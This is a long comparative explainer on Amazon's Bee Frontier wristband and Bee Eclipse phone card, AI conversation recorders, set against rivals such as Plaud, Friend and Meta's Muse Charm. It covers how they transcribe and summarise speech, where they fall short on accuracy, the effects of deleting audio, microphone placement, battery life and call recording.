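# Amazon's Bee Frontier and Bee Eclipse compared with rival AI conversation recorders

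## What the Bee devices are and how Amazon came to sell them

Bee Frontier and Bee Eclipse are small Amazon devices that pick up spoken conversation, which software turns into summaries, reminders and suggested tasks. The Frontier is a wristband that also clips to clothing. The Eclipse, a card about the size of a credit card, attaches magnetically to the back of a phone. Each has a button that turns the microphone on and off, and a light that shows when the microphone is on. The results appear in an app on the owner's phone or computer.

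Products like these go by several names, including AI note-taker, AI pendant and AI wearable. None of these names fits the whole group, because some of the devices hang round the neck and others stick to a phone. "AI recorder" does fit, meaning a small device that captures speech so that software can transcribe and summarise it. Amazon says, though, that Bee processes audio as it comes in and then deletes it, so nobody can play the conversation back. That leaves only a written record, made up of a transcript produced by speech recognition and the software's summaries of it.

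### What a buyer gets

Suppose two friends agree over coffee to have dinner on Thursday at seven. One of them is wearing a Frontier and pressed its button when they sat down. Afterwards, the Bee app shows a short summary of the conversation that mentions the dinner, and suggests a reminder. If the wearer has linked a calendar, Bee can also create the invitation. Amazon's announcement (2026) centres on similar everyday examples, such as coffee plans made in passing or dish soap that somebody meant to buy. Its example for the Eclipse is a phone call in which family or friends plan a holiday, and the owner wants to remember the arrival times and favourite restaurants mentioned.

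At launch, the Frontier cost $74.99 and the Eclipse $99.99, according to Rao's *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option* (2026). The calendar link in the dinner example also requires Bee Pro, a plan that costs $11.99 a month. Suggested tasks require the plan too, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Sells Bee Frontier for $74.99, Plans Phone-Mounted Eclipse* (2026). Someone who buys only the hardware gets a summary that mentions the dinner, but may have to set the reminder by hand.

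Amazon announced both devices on October 15, 2026, but put only the Frontier on sale that day. The Eclipse was to be "available soon", and EconoTimes reported four days later that Amazon had still not given a date. As of early December 2026, there was no sign in the press of an Eclipse reaching a customer. It may have shipped without press coverage, but it is safer to treat it as announced and not yet shipping. That weakens Amazon's position against Plaud, the maker of the best-known card recorders, because the Eclipse is the Bee device most like Plaud's.

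The United States is the only country where the Frontier is clearly on sale. Bee told customers on its help page that it shipped its earlier device only to American addresses. Amazon had disclosed no plans for Japan by October 19, according to *米アマゾン、AIデバイス「Bee Frontier」「Bee Eclipse」を発表 会話の要約や分析・Alexa+連携* (2026), a report from the Japanese mobile phone news site ケータイ Watch. Language is probably not the obstacle, since Bee listed 40 languages for the earlier device.

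### From start-up to Amazon product

Maria de Lourdes Zollo and Ethan Sutin founded Bee, a San Francisco start-up legally named Bluush Inc., in 2022. It had raised roughly $8.5 million by the time Amazon bought it, a small sum for a hardware company. ETCentric's *Amazon Buying Startup Bee, Maker of the Pioneer AI Bracelet* reports the funding figure, citing Bloomberg.

Bee's first device was the Bee Pioneer, which journalists saw at the CES electronics show in January 2025. It cost $49.99 and had most of what the Frontier has now: a wristband or a clip, two microphones, a single button and a green light. Bee also offered an Apple Watch app for people who didn't want to wear another device.

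Zollo announced the sale to Amazon on LinkedIn on July 22, 2025. The deal had not yet closed, and Amazon did not disclose the price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon buys wearable AI device maker Bee for an undisclosed sum* (2025). ETCentric reported that Amazon offered jobs to all of Bee's employees.

Before it bought Bee, Amazon had shut down its own line of wristbands, Halo, in 2023, and its Alexa assistant was mostly used through speakers at home. *Amazon goes shopping for an AI wearable* (Oreskovic, 2025) connected the purchase with the work of Panos Panay, the Amazon executive then updating Alexa for generative AI. Six months later, Zollo, who had sold the company to Amazon, gave a similar reason in an interview for TechCrunch's *Why Amazon bought Bee, an AI wearable*, saying that Bee understood life outside the house and Alexa understood life inside it. That same month, Amazon declined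 to tell GeekWire whether it planned to connect Bee with Alexa. The Frontier came with a link to Alexa+, the generative-AI version of the assistant, in October 2026.

In between, Bee's team added features. Zollo wrote in January 2026 that Bee had shipped four major ones in 90 days, which puts most of the work in late 2025. Amazon published the list:

- Voice Notes lets the wearer press the button and dictate a thought.
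- Actions connects Bee to email and calendar, so that a remark about sending an email can lead to a draft.
- Daily Insights looks for patterns across weeks of conversation, such as shifts in mood or in relationships, and recommends personal goals.
- Templates fits a summary to its setting, for instance a study plan from a lecture. Amazon still described it in the future tense in January, and by October it was part of the product.

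These features moved Bee away from note-taking. According to Amazon, many of its first customers bought the Pioneer for meetings and lectures, then began to ask it about themselves, such as what promises they had lost track of or how they really spent their time. Amazon gives no figures, so it is hard to know how many customers used Bee this way. But its account does explain the product's direction, because describing how someone spends their weeks requires many hours of recorded speech rather than the single recording needed to summarize a meeting.

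### What Amazon means by ambient AI

Amazon calls this direction ambient AI. Before the purchase, Bee's website similarly promised a "personal, ambient intelligence", in a passage Oreskovic quoted at the time. In its preview of CES 2026, Amazon (2026) described ambient AI as products that are there when people need them and otherwise "disappear into the background, always ready". That description also fits a Ring security camera, which Amazon counted as ambient AI.

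A narrower and more useful definition of ambient AI is AI that gathers context in the background and acts without waiting for a request each time. Bee plainly gathers context, but it acts in more modest ways. It proposes goals, brings up products the owner mentioned, and drafts emails without being asked each time, though only after the owner has connected the relevant accounts. It mostly makes suggestions and leaves the owner to act on them.

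### The rivals

Seven other products do enough of the same work to make a fair comparison.

- Plaud's card recorders, the Note and the Note Pro, hold magnetically to the back of a phone and mainly serve people who want notes from calls and meetings.
- The Plaud NotePin does that job in the form of a small capsule to wear.
- Pocket is another recorder that attaches magnetically to a phone.
- Omi is a small wearable with open-source software, meaning that outside developers can read and change the code, and it can listen throughout the day.
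- Friend is a pendant that listens and then sends text messages to its wearer, and its maker sells it as a companion more than a note-taker.
- Muse Charm is a device from Meta that was still forthcoming on October 25, 2026, when the technology writer Siegler (2026), in *Bee Here Now*, expected it to overlap with Bee.
- Stream, from the start-up Sandbar, is a ring into which the wearer speaks notes and questions.

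### Listening all day, and answering back

Tom's Guide's *I wore Amazon's Bee AI for a month* distinguishes the Bee from Plaud, which it describes as merely transcribing. After first trying the Bee, the reviewer told Amazon that it did not seem to be a transcription tool, and the review stands by that impression. Much of the difference is in how long each device runs, and less of it is in their shape.

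Continuous capture means listening for hours at a stretch, rather than starting a recording for one meeting or call and stopping it at the end. Bee has a button for starting and stopping, as a meeting recorder does, so its automatic shut-off is a better guide to which kind of device it is. On the Pioneer, the owner chooses how much silence must pass before the device stops, from 5 minutes to 24 hours. At 5 minutes, capture ends soon after the talking does. At 24 hours, the microphones usually stay on until somebody presses the button or the battery runs down, because few people go a whole day without a sound near them. The Frontier has a similar setting. OODA Loop's *Amazon acquires Bee, the AI wearable that records everything you say* described the Pioneer as recording everything unless the user muted it, which was a fair account of how Bee hoped people would wear it, though not of the only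 way they could.

The case for leaving it on is that people rarely know in advance which conversation will matter. Siegler had a good example. A hotel charged for a drink at the bar that Siegler had not ordered, and the Bee had caught the exchange with the bartender. Nobody starts a recorder before ordering a drink. What Siegler had at the end was a written summary that matched Siegler's own memory, which is some help in an argument with a hotel and rather weak as proof, as Siegler more or less conceded. (Siegler also remarked in passing that Bee can make recordings. That contradicts Amazon's statement that Bee never stores audio, and the review does not explain the discrepancy.)

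The objection to it is that a microphone running all day also picks up other people. Siegler had enrolled no one else's voice, but the software soon worked out who the family members were, their names and what they wanted. Siegler found this impressive and "a bit creepy", which seems fair.

By contrast, Amazon's example for the Eclipse is a single phone call. Each time a recording starts, the software prompts the owner to get permission from the people on the line. Otherwise, Amazon says, the Eclipse works like the Frontier. Bee nonetheless advertises ambient AI that handles "both sides of every call" on its home page, *Your personal wearable AI*, though an owner who recorded every call would be prompted to get permission each time.

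Some AI recorders only listen, and the owner reads the results later. Others respond right away to what the wearer says, by voice or by message, as Friend does with text messages and Stream does through its chatbot. Siegler expects Muse Charm to go further and carry out tasks as an agent, meaning software that takes a series of steps towards a goal without instructions for each one.

Bee mostly belongs with the listeners. It has no speaker, and Siegler thought its simplicity was a large part of why it worked, after more ambitious gadgets such as the Humane pin had failed. But Pioneer wearers could already hold down a button to talk to Bee, Bee Pro includes a chat assistant in the app, and Alexa+ can now read out a Bee owner's to-do list. The answers all come from another device, so a Frontier owner who forgets the time of Thursday's dinner still has to use a phone, laptop or Echo speaker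 to check.

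## How Bee turns a conversation into summaries and reminders

Bee produces the reminder about Thursday's dinner in many processing steps, most of which run on servers rather than on the wristband. The company has described much of this process publicly, mainly in instructions for programmers who want to use their own Bee data. It has said less about the early steps, such as how sound gets from the wristband to the servers.

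### From the microphone to a transcript

The process starts when the wearer presses the button. The Frontier's two microphones pick up both friends, the coffee machine and the people at the next table. Amazon says that "advanced noise filtering" lets the device ignore what doesn't matter, even in a crowded restaurant, but it doesn't say how. Manufacturers usually fit two microphones because a sound reaches one slightly before the other, and software can use that delay to strengthen sound from one direction and weaken sound from elsewhere. Judging by the hardware, Bee's filtering probably works in a similar way.

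The transfer to the phone is also mostly inferred. The owner pairs the device with a phone during set-up, so the audio most likely travels to the phone over a short-range radio link, and from there over the internet. Bee says more clearly where it ends up. In describing its command-line tool, which lets owners fetch their data by typing commands, Bee says that it produces transcripts inside "secure compute units", meaning its protected servers. This fits with the Pioneer's sales page, where Bee says that it is testing AI models that run directly on the device but is not ready to release them broadly.

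If the friends meet in a basement café with no signal, it is unclear whether the wristband or the phone stores the audio until the connection returns. Bee engineer Steve Korshakov (2026) explains in *Privacy-Preserving Intelligence for an Always-On Personal Agent* that Bee's software can keep working while the owner's phone is offline, but this applies only to material already on the servers.

Speech recognition begins while the friends are still talking. Bee's *Realtime Sync*, a guide to its live data feed, shows the transcript arriving in snippets. Each snippet has text, a speaker label such as "speaker_1", and a code that identifies its conversation.

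Bee may run speech recognition a second time after a conversation ends. In the sample of a finished transcript that Bee publishes, every line has a start and end time, and the transcript as a whole is marked "realtime: false". Bee doesn't explain the marking, but a second pass would make sense because later words can help correct earlier ones. For example, a later remark about getting home early could help the software tell whether someone in a noisy café said "seven" or "eleven". If this guess is right, Bee has to hold the audio at least until the conversation is over, which is longer than a buyer might assume from Amazon's phrase "processed in real time".

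Next comes speaker labelling, which means working out who said which words. Software first sorts the speech by voice, without knowing whose voices they are, and this gives labels such as "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2". It then tries to attach a name to each. The owner is the easy case, because the owner trains the software on their own voice during set-up. (In January 2026 Amazon wrote that Bee needs "no setup, no training", but Bee lists voice training among the steps for the Pioneer, and Siegler went through something similar with the Frontier.)

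How the software names everybody else is less certain. It identified Siegler's family without voice samples, so it presumably picks up names from the conversation, for instance when one person says "Thanks, Anna" and another answers.

Video meeting software can identify speakers more easily because each participant usually speaks through a separate connection that already carries a name. A wristband records all the voices mixed together, and telling them apart becomes harder as the group grows. GovTech Singapore warns in its *FAQs* for the transcription tool Scribe that the tool may be less accurate about who said what when there are more speakers. Users may then have to fix the summary by listing the participants and their roles.

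Bee deletes the audio after transcribing it. On its home page, Bee describes audio as "processed instantly and then deleted" but gives no figure for how long this takes.

### From the transcript to a reminder

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, most likely produces the summaries and reminders. According to Korshakov, Bee runs many models on its own servers so that it never has to send unencrypted conversations to an outside AI company. Korshakov does not say which model does which job.

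Bee's system first lists a new conversation as "processing", then as "processed", with a title and a short summary. A long enough pause presumably marks the end of a conversation, though Pioneer owners can also start the processing themselves by double-pressing the button. The stored version adds a longer summary, the location, and web links that the software has extracted from the conversation.

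To find tasks, the software has to recognize that "let's have dinner on Thursday at seven" is a commitment and that "we should have dinner some time" probably isn't. It also has to turn "Thursday" into a date, because each task in Bee's data feed includes an alarm time, along with a line of text and a mark showing whether the owner has done it. Bee's *MCP*, a guide to connecting Bee with AI assistants such as Claude, lists separate commands for accepting and dismissing suggested tasks, so an owner who reviews the suggestions may catch a reminder set for the wrong Thursday.

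Bee processes voice notes in fewer steps than conversations. If the wearer holds down the button after the friend has left and says "book a table for Thursday", Bee's software transcribes the note. It can also tidy up the wording, write a reply and add a task.

The longest-lasting results are what Bee calls facts. According to a text for AI agents that work with Bee's data, Bee extracts the owner's preferences, relationships, work projects, commitments and personal details from transcripts (Bee, 2026). From the coffee conversation, it might record that the owner no longer likes seafood. Each fact has a date and is marked as confirmed or pending, so Bee evidently expects some to be wrong. Owners can correct or delete facts.

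These facts and the stored summaries make up Bee's memory. With Bee Pro, the software also writes a daily summary, which in Bee's sample file covers conversations, email, calendar events and places. Owners can search this material by keyword or by meaning. A search by meaning for "dinner plans" could find the coffee conversation even if neither friend used the word "plans".

Linked accounts give Bee information that nobody said aloud. Bee says access to email lets it find important messages and suggest follow-ups, and calendar access adds context to the day. If the friend writes on Wednesday to move dinner to eight, the software could notice the clash, though Bee does not give that example. Photos and health data mainly add to the diary. Amazon describes photos as a "visual layer" on daily memories, and health data from an iPhone as part of a more complete picture of the owner's wellness.

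Korshakov contrasts this with an ordinary chatbot, which stops after answering a request. Bee keeps its memory on the servers so that its software can work for days at a time without draining the owner's phone. This setup is the technical basis for what Amazon calls ambient AI. Bee has published much less about how the software chooses what to suggest and when.

### What ten million tokens a year amounts to

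Korshakov estimates that one wearer captures about ten million tokens a year, or about 27,400 a day. A token is the unit of text a language model processes, usually a short word or part of a longer one. At 0.75 words per token, a common rule of thumb for English, 27,400 tokens is about 20,500 words, or about 137 minutes of speech at 150 words a minute.

That is about a seventh of a sixteen-hour waking day, which seems plausible for someone who wears the device most of the time, especially as it would include what other people say. But ten million tokens is a round number from a talk, and Korshakov does not explain what it covers. If it includes emails or text generated by Bee's software, the amount of speech is smaller.

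Even so, the estimate presumably helps to explain why Bee condenses conversations into summaries and facts. Over a year it comes to 7.5 million words, or roughly 80 novels. Hardly anyone would read that back, and putting all of it through a language model every time the owner asked a question would be slow and expensive. However, details missing from the summaries become hard to find, particularly for owners whose plan does not include transcripts.

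Suppose, for illustration, that the software gets 19 words out of 20 right. Over a day of about 20,000 words, it would still get about 1,000 wrong. Most of these errors would be harmless, since a garbled "well" or "actually" is unlikely to affect a summary. An error in a name, a time or a negative is more serious. "I can do Thursday" and "I can't do Thursday" differ by one faint consonant, and mishearing the second as the first could produce a plausible reminder for a dinner the speaker had declined.

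### How accurate Bee is in use

Siegler, who tried the Frontier in October 2026, was "honestly shocked" by how good it was, and found the summaries perhaps not fully accurate but close enough to jog the memory. The review appeared ten days after the Frontier went on sale, so the trial was fairly short. Before that launch, Corey Quinn, a self-described skeptic, had called Bee "distressingly, upsettingly good" in *Skeptic's hands-on review*.

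Impressions like these are some evidence that Bee is useful, but they are not measurements. People can check Bee only against conversations they remember, as Siegler did with the hotel bartender. They will probably miss mistakes about conversations they have forgotten, which are the ones they most need Bee for.

This matters more for some owners than for others. The customer reviews Bee chose for its home page include warm praise from a person with impaired hearing and from a person with ADHD who reports being very forgetful. Both may find it harder than most people to spot an error.

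Bee's claims about accuracy go further than Siegler's. On the Pioneer's sales page, Bee promises "perfect understanding" even on a busy construction site. But Bee's *Agentic Now*, another guide for programmers, includes a much less flattering example, the sample output for a 40-minute conversation in February 2026. The title, "AMI and CloudInit troubleshooting", is clear and specific, and refers to setting up cloud servers. The three lines of transcript below it are a mess. Each gives the speaker as "Unknown", and one, probably mistranscribed, reads "And then my buddy draws that one on the conversation."

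Three lines are too few to show how often this happens, and Bee may have edited the sample. But they illustrate a general risk that a tidy summary is based on a poor transcript. A language model can often infer the subject of a conversation from a few technical terms, so an owner who reads only the title and summary has no sign that the transcript may be wrong.

Distance and overlapping speech make a poor transcript more likely. A friend across a café table is usually farther from the wristband than the wearer is, so the friend's voice reaches the microphones more faintly and with more background noise. When the two talk over each other, the software has to separate their voices from a single sound, and it may drop some words or assign them to the wrong person. If the friend says "I'll book it" and the software attributes those words to the wearer, the wearer gets a reminder for something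 the friend agreed to do.

Television causes a different kind of error. Filtering can reduce sounds that are unlike speech, such as the noise of a coffee machine, but an actor's voice is speech. Unless the software identifies the voice as a broadcast, it could add a character's promise to call a lawyer to the owner's to-do list. Voice training should help, because the software can give more weight to promises in the owner's voice. That only works when the speaker labels are right, and Bee's sample had none.

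The automatic shut-off also causes gaps. Bee stops recording after 15 minutes of silence, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare*, so someone who reads quietly for twenty minutes and then gets a visit from a colleague will probably have no record of the visit unless they pressed the button again. A programmer who relies on the live feed can also miss passages, because Bee does not guarantee delivery of every snippet. It recommends a full export to anyone who needs a complete record.

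### Whether Bee can also make recordings

Owners who doubt a transcript apparently can't replay the conversation to check it. Amazon says that audio isn't stored, and Bee says the same in its answers to questions about the Pioneer, although a passing remark by Siegler about recordings suggests that replay is possible.

The lists of what owners can retrieve are better evidence than the promises, because any owner with some technical skill can test them. Bee offers 34 commands that let an AI assistant work with an owner's data, including transcripts, facts, tasks, voice notes, places and photos. None of the commands retrieves audio. Even voice notes appear as text in Bee's data feed, and the export tool produces only text files.

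The confusion probably comes from Amazon's loose use of the word "recording". In its launch announcement, Amazon rules out stored audio on any Bee device, but in the same sentence it refers to getting permission "each time a recording is started". In January it wrote that the green light shows when the device is "recording". A customer could easily conclude from this that Bee keeps the sound.

A buyer should therefore assume that there will be no audio to play back. It is less clear how firmly Amazon has committed to deleting the audio. Amazon promises to do so on product pages and in announcements, but its *Privacy Notice* (2026), to which Bee's website directs users, covers the company's services in general and contains no separate promise about Bee audio.

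### What deleting the audio costs

Bee users can't replay a conversation to check its transcript. If two friends disagree about whether they planned dinner for seven or eight, and the transcript has "seven", they can't tell whether the software misheard. iFixit's *PLAUD NotePin* describes the Plaud NotePin as a voice recorder that combines a traditional dictaphone with AI for transcribing and summarizing, so its owner can listen to the recording.

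Audio is also useful for correcting speaker labels. Webex's *Tag speakers in your meeting recordings* explains how the host of a video meeting can play a passage by an unidentified speaker and fill in the name. A Bee owner who finds a line by "Speaker 2" has to guess from the words alone. As speech recognition improves, a Plaud owner can also run an old recording through newer software and may get a better transcript, which a Bee owner can't do with only the old transcript.

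The lack of audio is a good reason to choose a Plaud over a Bee for a journalist who needs an exact quotation, or a patient who wants to be sure what dose the doctor mentioned. It matters much less for a dinner plan, which can be settled with a text message.

When Bee deletes audio, the device's owner loses the recording but gains privacy. No one can steal, leak or demand a recording that no longer exists, and a recording reveals things that a transcript leaves out, such as a person's tone of voice. Saving storage space is unlikely to be Bee's motive. At 24 kilobits per second, which is enough for clear speech, Korshakov's 137 minutes a day would take up about 25 megabytes, or 9 gigabytes a year, and many phones could hold several years of that.

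Deleting the audio has limited benefit, though, because the transcript still contains what was said. Korshakov says that wearers usually tell friends and family extremely sensitive things within the first week.

Other organizations have made different choices:

- Apple deletes the audio too. Apple's *Myna Third-Party Participant Notice* describes an internal tool for meeting notes that processes sound in the memory of the employee's own device and then discards it. Unlike Bee, it also produces the transcript on that device.
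- Brown University takes a middle course with its transcription service. According to Brown University's *Transcribe Data Handling (Level 2)*, transcripts stay until the user deletes them, while the audio and video files do not.
- Meta keeps audio from its AI glasses. In Meta's *AI GLASSES LEGAL*, the company says it stores recordings of voice interactions by default to help improve its products. That policy covers people talking to the glasses, and Meta may choose differently for the Muse Charm.

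Bee could also compromise by keeping audio for a day or so, while the owner still remembers enough to correct mistakes. But it would have to give up a promise that is easy to understand, and store a day's worth of other people's voices for every customer.

The loss is greatest for Frontier owners who don't pay for Bee Pro. According to Bee's plan comparison, the free plan, Bee Basic, includes summaries but no transcripts and stores material for only 14 days. These owners can't replay or read a conversation and have only the software's summary of it. On that plan, if Siegler had first noticed the hotel's charge on a card statement three weeks later, the summary would have been gone too.

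## How the shape of the device decides what it can record

Because Bee deletes its audio, users can't go back to a recording to check a sentence the microphones captured poorly. How well the microphones pick up speech depends a good deal on where the device is, whether on a wrist, under a coat, or in a bag across the room.

### Distance from the mouth

In open air, doubling the distance between a speaker's mouth and a microphone halves the sound pressure at the microphone. Echoes complicate this indoors, but the rule is good enough for a café table. A Frontier clipped to the wearer's collar might be 20 centimetres from the wearer's mouth and a metre from a friend's, so the wearer's voice arrives about five times as strong as the friend's. If the Frontier is on a wrist resting on the table, the distances are more like 50 and 70 centimetres, and the wearer's voice is only 1.4 times as strong.

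A collar is therefore a better place for dictating notes, but a device on the wrist records a conversation better while the wearer's arm rests on the table. When the two friends get up to leave, the wearer's arm drops and the microphones move farther from both mouths. A remark on the way out, such as "make it eight, actually", may be too faint to transcribe.

Bee co-founder Ethan Sutin had a simpler rule for the Pioneer, according to the blog post *Can the Bee Pioneer finally make AI wearables useful?* (2025). If the wearer can hear the other person, even in a busy place, the device should pick up both of them. That seems optimistic, because people in noisy rooms can lean in, watch lips and ask for repeats, which a wristband can't do.

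The rival shapes put the microphones elsewhere:

- A pendant such as Friend hangs on the chest, perhaps 30 centimetres below the mouth, and faces whoever is opposite. This is a good position until the wearer zips up a coat.
- A ring can get closer than anything else. Someone who raises a hand to speak into the Stream ring may be 5 centimetres from the microphone, which makes the voice ten times as strong as it would be at 50 centimetres. That helps with a note dictated on a noisy street, but not with anyone else's half of a conversation.
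- A card on the back of a phone goes wherever the phone goes. The middle of a meeting table is close to ideal, although a phone lying face up has the card underneath it.
- A device in a pocket has cloth on every side. Cloth dulls high-pitched sounds the most, including consonants such as "s" and "t", so the owner usually has to take the device out.

Rubbing against the microphone can obscure speech more than distance does. A shirt cuff brushing the microphone opening is a few millimetres away, while the voices are at least half a metre away, so even a soft rustle can drown out a word. Wristbands also knock against desks and keyboards, clips catch on scarves and seat belts, and pendants swing against buttons.

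A second microphone helps with sleeve noise because a cuff usually brushes one opening harder than the other, so software can rely on the cleaner signal. It also helps isolate the wearer's voice, as Android Authority's *I tried a new AI wearable at CES 2025* (2025) reported of the Pioneer. Amazon advertises the Frontier's noise filtering for restaurants and offices but doesn't mention sleeves, which may be the harder problem for a wristband.

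### Remembering to wear it

Even a well-placed microphone is no use if the device is left in a drawer. The Frontier's hardware is simple enough to leave on most of the time. It has two microphones, one button and a USB-C charging port, with no screen, speaker or health sensors. Amazon claims up to seven days of battery life and an IP67 rating for dust and water resistance.

The 6 in the Frontier's IP67 rating means dust can't get in, and the 7 means the device should survive half an hour under a metre of fresh water. This is an improvement for a device worn on the wrist, which can get wet whenever people wash their hands. Bee told Pioneer owners to take the device off for showers and swimming, and they could then forget to put it back on. The Frontier should cope better, although its rating doesn't cover soap or strong jets of water.

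Many likely buyers already wear a watch. When Android Authority raised this with Bee's founders in January 2025, they said Apple's limits on watch software stopped Bee's Apple Watch app from doing everything the Pioneer did. Apple can lift those limits for its own software. The Apple Watch Series 12 and Ultra 4 have Siri Recap and Live Rewind, which TechRadar's *Amazon really wants AI listening wherever you go* describes as similar to what Bee offers. Someone who owns one of these watches has less reason to also wear a Frontier.

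Wearers could clip the recorder to their clothes, but people change clothes every day and can easily leave it on yesterday's shirt.

The Eclipse avoids this problem by attaching to something its owner already carries, so there is "nothing extra to remember", as Amazon puts it. It sticks to phones with Qi2 or MagSafe magnets, according to *Amazon launches two Bee AI recorders to remember everything you say* (Romero, 2026). The same magnets hold wireless chargers and wallets in place, so an owner presumably has to take the card off to use either. A phone without magnets would probably need a magnetic case.

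Many people also put their phones away over dinner, and the Eclipse goes into the bag with the phone, while a wristband like the Frontier stays at the table. The Eclipse will probably work best in meetings and on calls, when the phone is already out, and the Frontier in the unplanned conversations that Amazon's advertising is mostly about.

### How many hours of listening are in a week of battery

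Amazon claims a battery life of up to seven days for the Frontier and more than 21 for the Eclipse. Neither claim includes listening hours, which would be much more useful to a buyer, because even a small battery can last for weeks if the device sits idle.

Bee comes closest to an explanation with the Pioneer, describing its seven days as "160+ hours" that make "continuous AI presence" possible. But a week has 168 hours, so Bee may simply have converted days into hours. The wording suggests that the microphones stay on throughout, though Bee doesn't quite promise this.

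A Frontier that lasts a week could have listened for very different lengths of time:

- about 16 hours, if the microphones were on only for the 137 minutes of speech a day implied by Korshakov's token estimate
- 112 hours, if they were on for a sixteen-hour waking day
- 168 hours, if they were never off.

If the Frontier has a 150 milliamp-hour battery, which would be plausible for a wristband of its size, it stores about 555 milliwatt-hours at 3.7 volts. That allows an average power draw of 3.3 milliwatts over a week (168 hours). A tiny microphone can run on less than one milliwatt, so two could stay on all week. Continuously compressing speech and sending it to a phone would probably take more than the remaining power.

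If that is about right, the Frontier's battery can last a week while the device waits for sound, but not while it sends sound continuously. A quiet week would use much less of the battery than a talkative one. A teacher who wore the device through every lesson should expect to charge it more often than Amazon's "up to" figure suggests.

The automatic shut-off also affects how long a charge lasts. Bee's Pioneer stops by default after 15 minutes of silence, so six separate conversations in a day add an hour and a half of listening to silence if the wearer never presses the button to stop. A longer setting catches more unplanned conversations but uses more power. Amazon doesn't say which setting its claim of seven days of battery life is based on.

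Plaud handles this better because it gives separate figures for recording time and standby time. It has advertised about 30 hours of continuous recording and 60 days of standby for its original Note card, and about 20 hours and 40 days for the NotePin. Its support page for the NotePin S, a later version of the capsule, also describes a separate test for each. To test standby, owners charge the device fully and leave it unused. To test recording time, they record until the device shuts down, then transfer the file and check its length.

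The Eclipse's 21 days fall between the Note's 30 hours of recording and its 60 days of standby, so that figure is presumably based on a mix of listening and standby. Rao attributes the longer life to the Eclipse's size, which makes sense because a card has room for a larger battery than a wristband. But an owner who used the Eclipse for one hour-long call a day would get only 21 hours of listening in those 21 days, less than the 30 hours Plaud claims for the Note.

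Bee owners could run a version of Plaud's test themselves by setting the shut-off to its longest period, leaving a fully charged Frontier beside a radio tuned to a talk station, and noting when the transcripts stop arriving. Afterwards, they would have to delete several days of radio conversations from Bee's memory.

### Recording both sides of a phone call

The owner's half of a phone call is easy to record, but the other person's half is harder because the phone normally plays it quietly into one ear. AI recorders can capture it with ordinary microphones, a vibration sensor, or software.

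Ordinary microphones can record a phone call if the owner puts it on speaker, but then everyone nearby can hear it. Otherwise they pick up very little. A reporter for Fortune (2025) wore a Friend pendant during a call that ended the reporter's relationship. When the reporter asked for advice afterwards, the pendant's chatbot responded with a question about what had happened, as it had picked up only "fragments". A microphone on the chest would be expected to pick up about that much if the other person's voice came through the phone's earpiece. The Frontier also has only microphones, so its owners should probably expect much the same unless they put calls on speaker.

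An alternative is to record vibration. When a phone plays a voice, its speaker slightly shakes the phone's case as well as the air, and a sensor held firmly against the case can turn that shaking back into sound. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Recovering Smartphone Voice from the Accelerometer* (2022), chip-sized microphones and chip-sized motion sensors are physically very similar. They differ in the range of vibrations they cover, typically 50 to 15,000 a second for microphones and fewer than 50 for motion sensors.

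Most of the sound in speech is above 50 vibrations a second, so a sensor that records calls through a phone's case has to cover much of a microphone's range. It picks up less background noise than a microphone because a noisy café shakes the phone much less than the phone's own speaker does.

Plaud's card recorders, the Note and the newer Note Pro, have a vibration sensor for calls and ordinary microphones for meetings. The Note has a small switch to select between them, while the Note Pro switches automatically. Pocket also uses vibration to record calls.

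The method doesn't work with earbuds, because the phone's speaker is then silent and doesn't vibrate the case. When a user called urbanslider raised this on Pocket's community forum, the reply was that Pocket didn't support Bluetooth headsets and had to be attached to the phone, with the owner talking into the phone itself. The same limit should apply to any card that relies on vibration alone, and it is serious because many people take calls through earbuds.

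Pocket suggests using a desktop app to record calls while the owner wears headphones. Such software captures the sound digitally before it reaches a speaker, so both voices are clear and background noise hardly matters. It works best on computers, because Apple and Google largely block ordinary apps from recording phone calls, although iPhones have had built-in call recording since 2024. Where software works, it removes much of the reason to buy a card.

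It isn't clear which method the Eclipse uses. Its shape suggests vibration, since a card attached to the back of a phone is in the right place to pick it up, and the best-known rival uses that method. Bee's promise to process "both sides of every call" suggests software, because "every call" should include calls on earbuds. But Bee makes that promise on its home page without naming a device, and it may be loose advertising. Amazon also says the Eclipse works like the Frontier, which could mean something less attractive, that it has only ordinary microphones and needs the call to be on speaker.

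Vibration seems the most likely of these. Anyone who mainly wants to record calls is still better off waiting until the Eclipse ships and a reviewer has tested it both with the phone held to the ear and with earbuds. For now, Plaud's cards are the safer purchase for recording calls because their method and its limits are known.

### Away from the phone

Bee's long battery life depends on other machines doing most of the work. When Android Authority asked why Bee wasn't just an app, it was told that listening all day would drain a phone's battery too quickly, whereas a separate device could listen and leave the rest to the phone. At the time, the phone reportedly also transcribed the speech. Bee's servers now do that, but the wristband still seems to need the phone to reach them.

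If the owner goes for a run without the phone, the Frontier will lose a chat with a neighbour unless it can store the audio and send it to the app later. Neither Amazon's description of the Frontier nor Bee's description of the Pioneer mentions storage on the device, so it is safer to assume that the phone has to be nearby.

Plaud's devices keep recordings until the owner transfers them, which is why Plaud's battery test works even though the device ends up switched off. The Note and NotePin have 64 gigabytes of storage, enough for hundreds of hours of speech. They can record in a basement, on a plane, or in a meeting room where everyone has left their phones outside. But a lost NotePin may have a week of meetings on it, while a lost Frontier probably has little or nothing.

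### What Muse Charm adds

Meta has taken nearly the opposite approach to Bee. Its Muse Charm is a pocket-sized device for using Muse, the company's AI agent, and went on sale in the United States in early December 2026. It has a 2-inch touchscreen, speakers, a fingerprint sensor, two cameras and its own 5G connection, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget* (2026). It needs a phone only for the initial set-up.

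The Charm's most useful addition is probably the ability to answer questions aloud. An owner who forgets the time of Thursday's dinner can press a button and ask, even with the phone at home. According to the blog post that quotes Sutin, Bee left out a speaker because people wearing headphones want to hear replies through them and might not hear one from their wrist. That is sensible as long as the phone is always nearby, but the Charm is for people who want to leave their phone behind.

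The cameras let the owner ask about things that nobody has described aloud. Gizchina's *Meta Muse Charm Is Here* (2026) gives the example of showing the device an item and having Muse add it to a shopping list. Bee can manage a shopping list too, but only if somebody says the item aloud. The front camera is 5 megapixels and the rear one is 9, and Meta says they capture images only when the owner asks or taps the screen.

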